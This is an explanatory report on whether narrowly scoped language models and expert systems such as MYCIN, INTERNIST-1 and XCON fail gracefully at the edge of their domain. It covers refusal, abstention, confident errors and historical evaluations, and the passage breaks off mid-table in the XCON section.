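# Do narrowly scoped language models fail gracefully at the edge of their domain?

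## What counts as a domain boundary and as graceful failure

A narrowly scoped language model is one that its deployer has restricted to one subject or one kind of task. A bank may want an assistant that handles only account queries, for example, or a law firm may want a research tool that answers only from case law. The usual motives are reliability and cost, according to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026). Deployers who want reliability expect a restricted model to make fewer confident mistakes than one that takes on every question, and to stop when it reaches the edge of its field. This expectation predates language models. Builders of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s also kept to small fields, but McCarthy (1984) complained in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* that their programs "usually don't recognize their own limitations".

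### Expert systems, language models and four ways to narrow one

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules or facts taken from human specialists to problems in one field. These rules and facts are its knowledge base. Its inference engine checks which rules match the case at hand and draws conclusions, which may trigger further rules. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives an example rule from a program that configured computer orders. Roughly, if the current task is fitting modules into a cabinet and the program has already picked the next module to try, it checks whether the panel has space. The paper takes the word "expert" to imply narrowness as well as competence, and says the narrowness often explains the success. It also notes that the stored knowledge often came without any statement of its limits. A rule fires when its conditions match, and nothing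 in it marks the cases its writer never considered.

A language model has no such list of rules. It is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it stores what it learns about medicine or tax law in the same numerical weights as what it learns about grammar. After this pretraining, developers usually train the model to follow instructions, and then train it on people's preferences between answers to make it more helpful and less harmful. The resulting model will attempt almost any task. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) mentions shopping bots that give coding advice. An expert system for configuring computers could not have strayed like this, because it had no rules for any other subject. Developers who want a language model to stay within one domain have to limit its scope in some other way.

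Developers have four main ways to restrict a model to a domain. Where a field has enough text of its own, they can train a model on that text, either from scratch or by continuing the pretraining of a general model. Fine-tuning is cheaper and trains an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, which may include off-topic requests paired with a polite refusal. A system prompt is cheaper still. It contains the deployer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message, and can be as short as an order to answer questions about one subject and turn away everything else. With retrieval, software fetches documents from a chosen collection and gives them to the model to base its answer on. Only training from scratch on one domain keeps other subjects out of the model altogether. The other methods start with a general model and leave it with most of its abilities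 and its tendency to answer. Yunis and colleagues describe system prompts as easy to circumvent and treat it as an open question whether fine-tuning works any better on questions unlike its examples.

### Three boundaries that "domain" runs together

"Outside the domain" can refer to any of three boundaries. The permitted scope is the set of questions or tasks that the deployer wants the system to handle. Competence is the set of questions that the system answers reliably, which may be smaller or larger than the permitted scope. The third boundary is coverage, and a question is unfamiliar if the training data or knowledge base does not cover it well, whether or not it is in scope. A deployer can write down the permitted scope at the start, but competence can only be established through testing, and few outsiders can inspect a commercial model's training data.

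Safety engineers who work on self-driving cars already make similar distinctions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector as an example. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the detector may never learn it because it appears in so few training images. The detector may also fail to learn a sign that is in the training data, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and with those settings it happened not to learn that sign.

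For a language model, imagine a pharmacy chain whose assistant may answer questions about medicines only. Three invented questions each cross one boundary and no other:

- A customer asks for the capital of Australia. The training data covers the answer thoroughly and the model gets it right, but the question is out of scope.
- A customer asks which of two common antihistamines causes more drowsiness. This is in scope, and hundreds of leaflets in the training data contain the answer, yet the model mixes the two up. The question lies outside its competence.
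- A customer asks how many 62.5 mg tablets make up a 500 mg dose of a product that no training document mentions. The question is unfamiliar, but the model can divide, and it correctly answers eight.

The pharmacist ought to worry about a question that crosses two boundaries at once. If someone asks about a drug licensed last month, the data does not cover the drug and the model answers wrongly, but a filter that checks the topic lets the question through because it is about medicines.

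*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) measures how far competence can fall short of coverage, using Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model whose training data is public. The researchers searched that data for answers to a large set of trivia questions and found documents containing the answers to 10,672 of them. When told to answer or admit ignorance, the model got about 31% of those questions right. Pythia is small and old by current standards, the scoring required an exact match, and a second language model made most of the judgments about which documents contained an answer (it agreed with human annotators 83% of the time). The 31% is therefore not a good estimate for today's best models, but it is far below 100% for questions whose answers were in the training text.

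The mismatch also runs in the other direction. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, artificially brightened an image classifier's test photographs. Accuracy was 94% on the originals, 80% at a brightness factor of two and 38% at a factor of four. At a factor of two the photographs no longer look like the training set, so a monitor that rejected everything unfamiliar would mostly reject correct answers. It would also accept the classifier's errors on 6% of the original photographs. Guérin and colleagues therefore define a model's scope as the set of inputs x for which its output f(x) equals the true answer Ω(x), which is competence in the sense used above. They want researchers to judge a monitor by how well it rejects everything outside that set. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong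 Questions*, make a related complaint about detectors that treat a classifier's uncertainty as evidence that an input is unfamiliar. A classifier can also be uncertain about a familiar input because the input is ambiguous.

Coverage is still useful as a warning. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that models hallucinate most on facts that their training data represents weakly, so answers to unfamiliar questions deserve more suspicion. But coverage is only a proxy for the line between reliable answers and guessing, which *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as depending on the task and the prompt as well as the subject. The same model may answer a question competently in one wording but not in another.

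### Far outside and just outside

Distance from the boundary matters too. A request for a sonnet is far outside the pharmacy assistant's scope. A question about a dose for a dog uses nearly the same words as a legitimate customer's question, but is just outside the scope if the deployer meant only human medicines. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which presents a toolkit for classifying users' requests, grades test queries by this kind of distance. The closest come from the same broad category as the permitted queries, followed by queries from other categories in the same dataset, queries from a different dataset, and gibberish.

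Shaheen and Mendelson tested questions just outside the scope and questions far from it, using a gate that learns only from in-scope examples. The gate records which internal features of a language model tend to follow one another from layer to layer, then scores a new text by how unusual its sequence of features is. They found the nearby questions substantially harder to catch than the distant ones. The smaller of their two models did especially badly on a dataset with 150 finely divided types of request, many of which activated overlapping features. A published detection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how far outside the scope the test questions were, since a filter can score very well on distant questions and still miss nearby ones.

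Even a careful experimenter can misjudge whether a question falls outside a domain. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) tested retrieval from a collection of COVID-19 documents and used posts from the internet forum 4chan as off-topic queries. The collection turned out to contain answers to some of those posts, and the researchers had to label a sample of 201 by hand. The posts had seemed off-topic because of their source, but that doesn't show whether the documents answer them.

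### Errors, refusals and abstentions

A confident error is a wrong answer given with no sign that it may be wrong, which is harmful because the user has no cue to check it. A system fails gracefully when it detects that a case is beyond its competence and reports this, hands the case to someone else, or gives a weaker answer marked as such. The ideal goes back at least to the expert-system period. *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems* (Karp and Wilkins, 1989) lists graceful degradation of performance among the behaviours that such systems should have. Its opposite is brittleness, a sharp loss of performance, usually without warning, on problems that the builders did not foresee.

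Refusal means declining a query because it is out of scope, while abstention means declining it because the system does not know the answer. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a program that identifies birds. The program should report that it finds no bird when it is shown an apple. If it is shown a blurred bird, it should report that there is a bird but that the picture is too poor to name the species. A topic check is enough to handle the apple, but the program needs some measure of its own reliability to handle the blurred bird. A developer can build the topic check without attempting to measure reliability.

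Usage in the literature is looser. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer, whether the reason is the question, the model's knowledge or the harm an answer might do. It also recognises partial abstention, where the model says that it cannot answer and then offers a guess. A guess flagged in this way could well count as graceful failure. The narrower terms are worth keeping for scoped systems because a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered correctly. The pharmacy assistant that turns away the Australia question, for example, would have answered it correctly, so the refusal avoided no error.

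Both mechanisms can go wrong. A false refusal occurs when a system declines a query it should have answered, and Wen and colleagues report that training models to decline can produce too many of these. Statisticians have long considered errors and refusals together. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should reject a case, given the penalties for a mistake and for a rejection. The modern version, selective prediction, measures risk (the error rate among the queries a system chooses to answer) at each level of coverage (the share of queries it answers). Two systems should be compared at the same coverage, because otherwise the one that answers fewer queries has an advantage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares language models this way.

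### Counting confident errors

With these terms, simple accounting gives the effect of a restriction on confident errors. Let q be the share of queries that are out of scope, f the false refusal rate on in-scope queries, and r the refusal rate on out-of-scope queries. Let e_in and e_out be the rates of confident error among the queries that the system does answer, inside and outside the scope. Then:

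confident errors as a share of all queries = (1 − q)(1 − f)e_in + q(1 − r)e_out

The left-hand term is the share of queries that are in scope and get an answer, multiplied by how often that answer is confidently wrong. The right-hand term is the equivalent for out-of-scope queries that the filter fails to reject. Coverage is the same sum without the error rates, (1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − r).

In an invented example, one query in ten is out of scope (q = 0.10), and the system is confidently wrong on 5% of the in-scope queries it answers (e_in = 0.05) and 40% of the out-of-scope ones (e_out = 0.40).

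| Filter (invented figures) | r | f | Coverage | Confident errors, share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 8.5% |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.02 | 95.2% | 7.2% |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.02 | 89.2% | 4.8% |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 90.0% | 4.5% |

The strong filter removes a little under half of the confident errors, and the weak one removes about a seventh. The possible gain depends heavily on q. If only one query in a hundred were out of scope, with everything else unchanged, the total would be 5.35% without a filter and 4.95% with a perfect one, a difference few users would notice.

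False refusals also lower the error total, because a refused query cannot get a wrong answer. A system that declined every query would have zero errors, so an error rate reported without coverage is close to meaningless.

e_out is measured only on the out-of-scope queries that get through, so it changes with the filter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the out-of-scope queries are distant ones on which the model is wrong 10% of the time, and half are near ones on which it is wrong 70% of the time. The average error rate is still 40%. A filter that catches every distant query and no near one refuses 50% of out-of-scope queries, but it reduces out-of-scope errors only from 4.0% of all queries to 3.5%, because the model would have answered most of the refused queries correctly.

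In the last row of the table, where refusal is perfect, 4.5% of all queries still end in a confident error, and all of these errors are inside the permitted scope. Only a lower e_in can reduce that figure without refusing legitimate questions wholesale. Domain training or retrieval, unlike a topic filter, may lower e_in by improving the answers. Abstention may also lower it by withholding doubtful answers, though the model then answers fewer questions.

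## MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 and the patients their knowledge did not cover

Physicians treating a severe infection often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism. In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system to advise on this choice. It first covered bacteremia (bacteria in the blood), and *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) reported that it was starting to perform at a high level there. The group later added meningitis, inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN makes a good test of narrow scope because outside specialists measured its performance within its field, and the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy collected examples of what it did outside it.

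### How MYCIN reasoned

Buchanan (1981) reported in *Research on Expert Systems* that MYCIN's knowledge base contained 450 rules and 500 to 1,000 separate facts, such as the drug that doctors usually prescribe for streptococcal infections. One meningitis rule had seven conditions, including that the infection was fungal, the stain of the culture showed no organisms and the test for cryptococcal antigen was not positive. If all seven held, the rule counted as moderate evidence that the fungus *Cryptococcus* was not the cause.

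MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, which means working from the question back to the facts. It started with a goal, such as finding out which organisms might be causing the infection, and looked up every rule whose conclusion bore on that goal. It then checked each rule's conditions. If a condition depended on the type of infection, for example, finding the type became a new goal with its own rules. When the rules could not supply a fact, MYCIN prompted the physician, who could answer "unknown". It tried all the rules for a goal, even after one succeeded, because most rules gave only partial evidence.

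MYCIN used backward chaining, so it asked only for facts that some rule could use. This kept its questions relevant, but a physician could complete a consultation without getting a chance to report an unusual fact about the patient that no rule mentioned.

The partial evidence took the form of certainty factors, numbers from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that experts attached to their rules. They are not probabilities. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors CF1 and CF2, MYCIN combined them like this:

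CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

Two rules with certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.4 combine to give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap. The order makes no difference, since the formula is the same as 1 − (1 − CF1)(1 − CF2), and the total never passes 1. But the total climbs quickly, so five rules with a factor of 0.4 each, none of them strong evidence, together give 0.92.

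But a high factor doesn't mean that the case belongs to MYCIN's domain. Suppose a drug reaction has given a patient a fever, a stiff neck and white cells in the spinal fluid, and no rule mentions drug reactions. The rules that link these findings to bacterial meningitis match exactly as they would for an infected patient, and the factor is still 0.76. The formula doesn't lower it to account for causes the rules omit. Unlike probabilities, the factors for rival explanations don't have to add up to a fixed total, so no remainder is left to represent such a cause.

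### Ten patients with meningitis

The Stanford group had already tested MYCIN on bacteremia, but the results were hard to interpret because the judges knew the source of the advice and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a better-designed test on meningitis cases. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student all prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.

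Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the 100 prescriptions. They read the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to what they would have given, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings together.

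| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
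| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but by only two ratings out of 80, so the safest conclusion is that it matched the specialists. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%. Even the top scores were low, as much because the evaluators disagreed with one another as because of bad prescribing. In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not win over a majority of the evaluators, it prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the eight evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug too and marked MYCIN down for omitting it. MYCIN also prescribed fewer drugs than the hospital's own doctors. Neither missed a treatable organism, but the doctors prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

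All ten patients had infectious meningitis, however. Yu and colleagues chose them for variety within the disease, and the several hundred other cases the group ran through the program were also meningitis. These tests therefore give information about e_in, the error rate inside the scope, but not about e_out. Yu and colleagues attributed part of MYCIN's success to thoroughness, since the program never leaves out a rare disease once someone has added it to the knowledge base. This advantage does not extend to diseases missing from the knowledge base.

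### Cholera, a new bacterium and a dead patient

When McCarthy called expert systems brittle, he meant both that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and that they fail to recognise their limitations. These faults are separate, because a program that is hard to extend can still be safe if it stops at its limits.

His main example of the failure to recognise limits is cholera. If a user reports that a patient has the cholera bacterium in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same 1984 lecture, explains that the damaged intestines keep losing fluid while the antibiotic is working, and that this fluid loss is likely to be fatal. MYCIN's rules led straight from facts about the patient to a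 treatment, without predicting what would happen to the patient in the meantime. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of each treatment, but only for the infections they had in mind.

The program also could not represent the danger. Its variables ranged over bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. Strictly speaking, they did not range over patients either, because MYCIN never compared one patient with another.

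The cholera advice is a reasonable answer to the question "which antibiotic?" It becomes a confident error if someone reads it as a complete treatment, because it includes no warning that the urgent part, treating the diarrhoea, is missing. The example comes from a lecture, not a real case, and McCarthy expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment. It is still worrying because the input was so ordinary. MYCIN accepted the organism and the site and recommended an antibiotic.

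MYCIN did carry at least one notice about its scope. When a user asked in one recorded session how to treat pneumococcal pneumonia, the program printed that it could currently treat bacteremia, meningitis and cystitis, that its knowledge base was incomplete, and that it would treat all other infections like bacteremia. Then it listed the drugs. This was arguably a graceful failure, since a user who read the notice would know that the advice was an extrapolation. But MYCIN's policy was still to answer using rules written for a different illness, and this policy could easily produce the cholera advice.

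*Expert Systems and Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1986) reports that a user who told MYCIN that the patient was dead received the reply "unrecognized response". MYCIN had no concept of death. To avoid interpreting free English, the program controlled the dialogue and accepted only single words or standard phrases. It also gave the reply "unrecognized response" to new bacteria. It had no entry for *Legionella*, for example, because doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease, which these bacteria cause, only after MYCIN was finished.

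This fixed vocabulary worked as a crude boundary check. It kept MYCIN from giving advice about names outside it, but it did not check whether the program could handle the case. A doctor who typed "Legionella" learned at once that MYCIN could not help. If the laboratory had not yet identified the organism, the doctor would have entered the same patient's age, fever and test results in familiar terms, and the check would have caught nothing. Cholera got through because MYCIN accepted the organism's name, although the program had none of the knowledge needed to keep the patient alive. The message was also of little use, since the same two words covered a dead patient and a new species. A language model accepts any text and has no such check built in.

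### Whose job it was to notice

Buchanan, who had worked on MYCIN, was frank about such limits three years before the cholera lecture. His list of what expert systems could do in 1981 reads mostly as a list of shortcomings:

- They covered narrow domains.
- They had a limited language for expressing facts and relations.
- They relied on limiting assumptions about the problem and how to solve it, which experts needed help to understand.
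- Their input and output followed rigid forms.
- So did their explanations.
- They had "little knowledge of own scope and limitations".
- Builders could extend a knowledge base, but had little help with the initial design.
- A single expert had to control what went into it.

On the sixth point, he added that the programs offered little guidance about whether a new problem suited them. He recalled that Socrates thought it wise to know when not to claim expertise.

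The list also helps explain why the domains were narrow. One researcher estimated that his system's knowledge base grew by about two rules a week, after allowing for finding and correcting errors, and Buchanan thought the two years spent building MYCIN were comparable. Buchanan advised builders to pick problems that did not involve an indefinite number of common-sense facts. Limiting the domain this way was sensible engineering, but it meant that the domain's edge depended partly on how much time the builders had, and a patient's illness can easily fall partly inside such a domain and partly outside it.

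Buchanan also gave evidence that the technology allowed a program to abstain. When MYCIN could neither infer a fact nor get it from the physician, it made a best guess from the facts it had. If too many were missing, it displayed a message that it did not know enough about the case to reach any reliable conclusion. But missing data triggered this warning, so it would protect a patient whose test results had not come back and would not protect one whose complete record pointed to a disease outside the rules. In the cholera example, no fact that MYCIN would have requested was missing.

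McCarthy conceded that MYCIN does reasonably well without common sense, provided that its user has common sense and understands the program's limits. When he asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors, some said it would be if somebody kept the knowledge base up to date with new tests, diagnoses and antibiotics. Others thought it was far from usable outside experiments because it could not detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that the second view came partly from programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots, since a doctor could read the documentation.

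In the discussion after the lecture, which appears in *Common Sense Reasoning*, an audience member proposed that at least two of the three parties (program, physician and patient) needed common sense for the patient to be safe. McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed it too. This is a fair defence of MYCIN as a tool for specialists, but it leaves the physician to recognise when a case is beyond the program's limits. Whether people do this well is a question for studies of users, covered in a later section. MYCIN's record cannot settle it, because the program never went into routine use. McCarthy's remedy was to give programs general knowledge of the everyday world, a proposal that comes up again with language models trained for a single domain.

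### INTERNIST-1 and the 23 cases it never saw

The MYCIN examples don't show how often real patients fall outside an expert system's knowledge, but there is a figure for INTERNIST-1, a program from the University of Pittsburgh. Jack Myers, a physician, Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Randolph Miller, who joined them as a medical student, built it to cover all of general internal medicine, whereas MYCIN covered one group of infections. The gaps in INTERNIST-1's knowledge base were within its permitted scope, so a topic filter could not have found them.

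*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base with profiles of more than 500 diseases, which had taken 15 person-years to build. Each profile lists the findings that can occur with a disease and scores them on how strongly they suggest the disease, from 0 to 5, and how often patients with the disease have them, from 1 to 5. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, fever scores 0 on the first scale because it occurs with many other illnesses, and 4 on the second because most patients with the disease have it. Each finding also has an importance rating, which is the same for every disease.

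INTERNIST-1 scored every disease that could account for at least one of the patient's findings. A disease gained between 1 and 80 points for each finding it explained. It lost points for expected findings that the patient did not have and for the patient's findings that it could not explain. The program then compared the leading disease with its competitors, which were roughly the diseases that explained the same findings and no others. If the leader had no competitor, or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one, INTERNIST-1 diagnosed that disease. Otherwise it asked more questions. If it ran out of useful questions, it listed the candidates in order and reported that it could not decide between them.

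Only the leading disease's margin over the next one counted, not its own score. INTERNIST-1 could therefore give a firmer answer when the correct disease was missing from its knowledge base. Suppose three competing diseases score 100, 60 and −40, and the one with 100 is correct. The top two are only 40 points apart, so the program asks further questions and may end by listing both. If the correct disease is removed from the knowledge base, the disease with 60 points leads by 100, and the program concludes at once that the patient has it, even though the evidence for it has not changed.

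A wrong conclusion could also hide the evidence against it. Once INTERNIST-1 concluded that a patient had a disease, it attributed every observed finding on that disease's profile to it, removed those findings from further consideration and could not reverse the conclusion later. It then analyzed the remaining findings. If the patient had a disease missing from the program's knowledge base, some of its signs might remain unexplained if they were very distinctive, but if they were common, the wrong diagnosis might account for all the important ones.

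Miller and colleagues tested the program on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published. In each case, a physician called the case discussant reasons through the evidence before the pathologist reveals the answer. The group took cases from 1969, a year it had not used during development, and did not change the knowledge base during the trial. The 19 test cases contained 43 major diagnoses.

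| Outcome | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated firmly | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, stated tentatively | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Correct diagnosis missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong disease, stated firmly | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong disease, stated tentatively | 6 | 5 | 2 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), while the hospital's clinicians found 65% and the discussants 81%. But 5 of its 22 firm diagnoses were wrong (23%), a slightly lower rate than the clinicians' 26% or the discussants' 28%. Its tentative diagnoses were wrong more often, in 6 of 14 cases (43%). These numbers are small, but they suggest that, for diseases in its knowledge base, the program's tentative diagnoses did deserve less trust than its firm ones. Miller and colleagues still judged it too unreliable for clinical use. Its most frequent fault, with six instances, was attributing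 a finding to the wrong disease.

To select the 19 cases, members of the project read the final diagnoses of 42 consecutive cases before entering any patients, and rejected every case with a major diagnosis that was missing from the knowledge base. That removed 23 of the 42, or 55%. Miller and colleagues reasoned that such a case would not be a fair test, because the program cannot conclude a diagnosis that is not in its knowledge base. This is right if the aim is to test the reasoning, but a hospital cannot screen patients this way, because nobody there knows the final diagnosis when the patient arrives. According to the paper, the missing diseases were neither rarer nor more complex than the ones that remained.

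How much the selection flattered the program can only be estimated, since nobody ran the other 23 cases. Call k the share of major diagnoses that the knowledge base holds, and s the share of those that the program gets right. Over all diagnoses, it gets

k × s

right, because it cannot get any of the others. Miller and colleagues put k at roughly 70–75%, and s was 58% in the trial. That gives an overall score of about 41–44%. The clinicians' and discussants' scores should stay about where they were, if the excluded diagnoses really were no harder. The program's shortfall against the hospital clinicians would then be 21 to 24 percentage points, compared with 7 in the published table. Even this may be generous, since it assumes that a disease missing from the knowledge base does not disturb the diagnosis of other diseases in the same patient. INTERNIST-1's habit of crediting findings to the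 wrong disease makes that doubtful.

The value of k is uncertain. Buchanan, citing a private communication from Pople, had written a year earlier that the program's 500 or so diagnoses covered about 30% of internal medicine. The two figures may well measure different things, since common diseases make up a larger share of a hospital's case records than of a textbook. But the two papers would have given a physician very different estimates of how much of the field INTERNIST-1 covered.

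The knowledge base could lack findings as well as diseases. Users had to describe each patient with a vocabulary of about 3,550 findings, and Miller and colleagues list the lack of a term for an important finding as one source of error. A user without the right term had to leave the finding out or choose the nearest term, and either way nothing in the program's input showed that something was missing.

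Filling the gaps was slow. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that a single disease profile took two to four weeks of full-time work and drew on 50 to 250 journal articles. Pople wanted a richer knowledge base that could represent an illness's timing, severity and location in the body. Myers had already spent a decade on the existing one and objected that he did not have another hundred years. He and Miller instead moved the old knowledge base to microcomputers under the name Quick Medical Reference (QMR).

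### Four programs and 105 patients

*Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (Berner et al., 1994), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared QMR with three other commercial diagnostic programs, Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases based on actual patients, and the researchers entered the data in each developer's vocabulary. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses for every patient.

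The correct diagnosis appeared on the list in 52% of cases for the weakest program and 71% for the strongest. These scores cover all 105 cases, so the formula above applies to them. The strongest program must have had profiles for the diseases in at least 71% of the cases, but its score does not show how many of its misses were diseases it lacked and how many were diseases it had but failed to list. If each program had held the correct disease in 80% of cases (an invented figure), the weakest would have listed it in 65% of those cases and the strongest in 89%. A physician using the programs on all 105 cases would still have seen the correct diagnosis only 52% to 71% of the time.

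The strongest program produced a list without the correct disease for roughly 30 patients, and the weakest did so for roughly 50. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports from the same comparison that the correct disease was among the first five or ten suggestions in only about 35% to 45% of cases. Experts considered only 19% to 37% of a program's suggestions reasonable. On average, the programs listed fewer than half of the diagnoses on the experts' own lists.

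Each program suggested an average of about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant. A doctor who treats the output as a set of reminders can benefit from these and lose only the time spent on the rest. Berner and colleagues therefore recommended the programs for physicians who could use the relevant information and ignore the irrelevant. When the true disease was missing from the knowledge base, a physician following this advice would have had to reject every disease the program listed.

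## XCON: configuring computers in a domain that kept changing

XCON produced computer assembly plans for Digital Equipment Corporation, which began to use it regularly in January 1980. Bobrow and colleagues later called it "a real success story" for expert systems. A technician with a wrong plan often learns about the fault when a board doesn't fit or a cable doesn't reach, while a physician who reads a list of wrong diagnoses may have no quick way to find out they are wrong.

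Digital let customers choose from a long list of parts, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. About one order in five left out something the machine needed. Employees called technical editors found the gaps, decided where each part should go, and drew diagrams for the people who assembled the machine. Digital had tried three times to automate this work with conventional software and failed each time. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, took it on in December 1978. He called his program R1, and Digital came to call it XCON.

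### From a purchase order to a set of diagrams

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program that configured one model of computer, the VAX-11/780. The program's database covered the 420 components that Digital supported for that machine, with about eight properties for each. The entry for a disk drive, for example, gave its size, voltage and number of ports, and the controller and cable it needed. The program also had 772 rules, of which 480 dealt with configuration and the rest handled routine tasks such as counting parts and printing the result.

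XCON worked by forward chaining, which *An Overview of Expert Systems* (Gevarter, 1982) defines as reasoning from a set of conditions towards a possibly distant conclusion. (MYCIN worked backwards from its goal.) The starting conditions were the parts on the order, which XCON held in a working memory. On each cycle it looked for rules whose conditions all matched this memory and carried out the action of one of those rules. The action changed the memory, so different rules matched on the next cycle. Over 20 sample orders averaging 88 components each, XCON needed about 1,050 cycles per order.

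Each rule belonged to a subtask and could fire only while that subtask was active. There were six main subtasks. The following example applies McDermott's rules to an invented order. A customer orders a VAX with three memory controllers, one master tape drive, nine slave tape drives that depend on it, and a disk drive built for the wrong voltage.

1. XCON looks up every part and checks the order for serious problems. It replaces the disk drive with one of the right voltage. It marks the third memory controller as not to be configured and leaves a note telling the salesperson that a system can have only two. One master can serve only seven slaves, so it adds the part that turns a slave into a second master.
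2. It fills the processor's cabinet, using a template that lists the free spaces and their coordinates. Each module that goes in gets a power supply, and XCON adds one to the order if the customer has not bought enough.
3. It fills the expansion cabinets with circuit boards for the other devices. The best sequence depends on how urgently each device needs the processor's attention and how fast it transfers data, but slot types, power limits and space can rule that sequence out. XCON then tries less good sequences. If none fits, it adds another box to the order and starts the subtask again.
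4. It assigns connection panels to the cabinets.
5. It lays out the cabinets and free-standing devices on the floor.
6. It picks a cable for each connection, and then prints the diagrams.

XCON never had to undo a step, except in the third subtask, because McDermott had found an order of decisions in which the program could settle each step correctly from what was already in memory. He had expected to need rules that tested the finished work, but he reports in *The Formative Years* (1981) that they turned out to be unnecessary. This made the program fast, but it also removed a possible reason to doubt the result. XCON built only one configuration, so it had no alternative to compare it with, whereas INTERNIST-1 could compare its leading diagnosis with the next one and report that they were too close to separate.

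When XCON lacked a rule for a special case, it could apply a more general rule and keep running. For example, one rule installs a spare power supply for any module that needs one. A more specific rule, for modules called unibus adaptors, installs the supply together with a particular regulator, and another adds the regulator to the order if it is missing. When a general rule and a more specific one both matched, XCON used the specific one. If nobody had written the rules about the regulator, the general rule would still have matched, and XCON would have installed the power supply without its regulator and printed a diagram that looked like any other.

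### The exceptions that experts left out

The experts could not list the many exceptions on demand. They described the subtasks readily, and McDermott pressed them for special cases until they assured him that he had everything. Then they saw the program's output and asked how it could have done that. Most of the conditions it had missed were not obscure, and they usually seemed obvious once someone explained them. His prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders correctly. He guessed that it held half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

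Digital tested this version in October and November 1979 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts examined the diagrams, at first spending eight hours on a single order and later about an hour on each. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. After McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the rules and the database, the program configured the affected orders correctly.

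XCON's later accuracy is harder to establish than its reputation suggests. Middlesex University's course notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, credit it with 80,000 orders by 1986, 95–98% accuracy and savings of $25 million a year, but don't define accuracy. The better-documented figures measure several different things.

| Period | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 1979 | 12 mistakes in 50 orders | Errors that experts found before any corrections | McDermott |
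| Early 1980 | All but 9 of more than 300 orders | Configurations that experts judged acceptable | McDermott |
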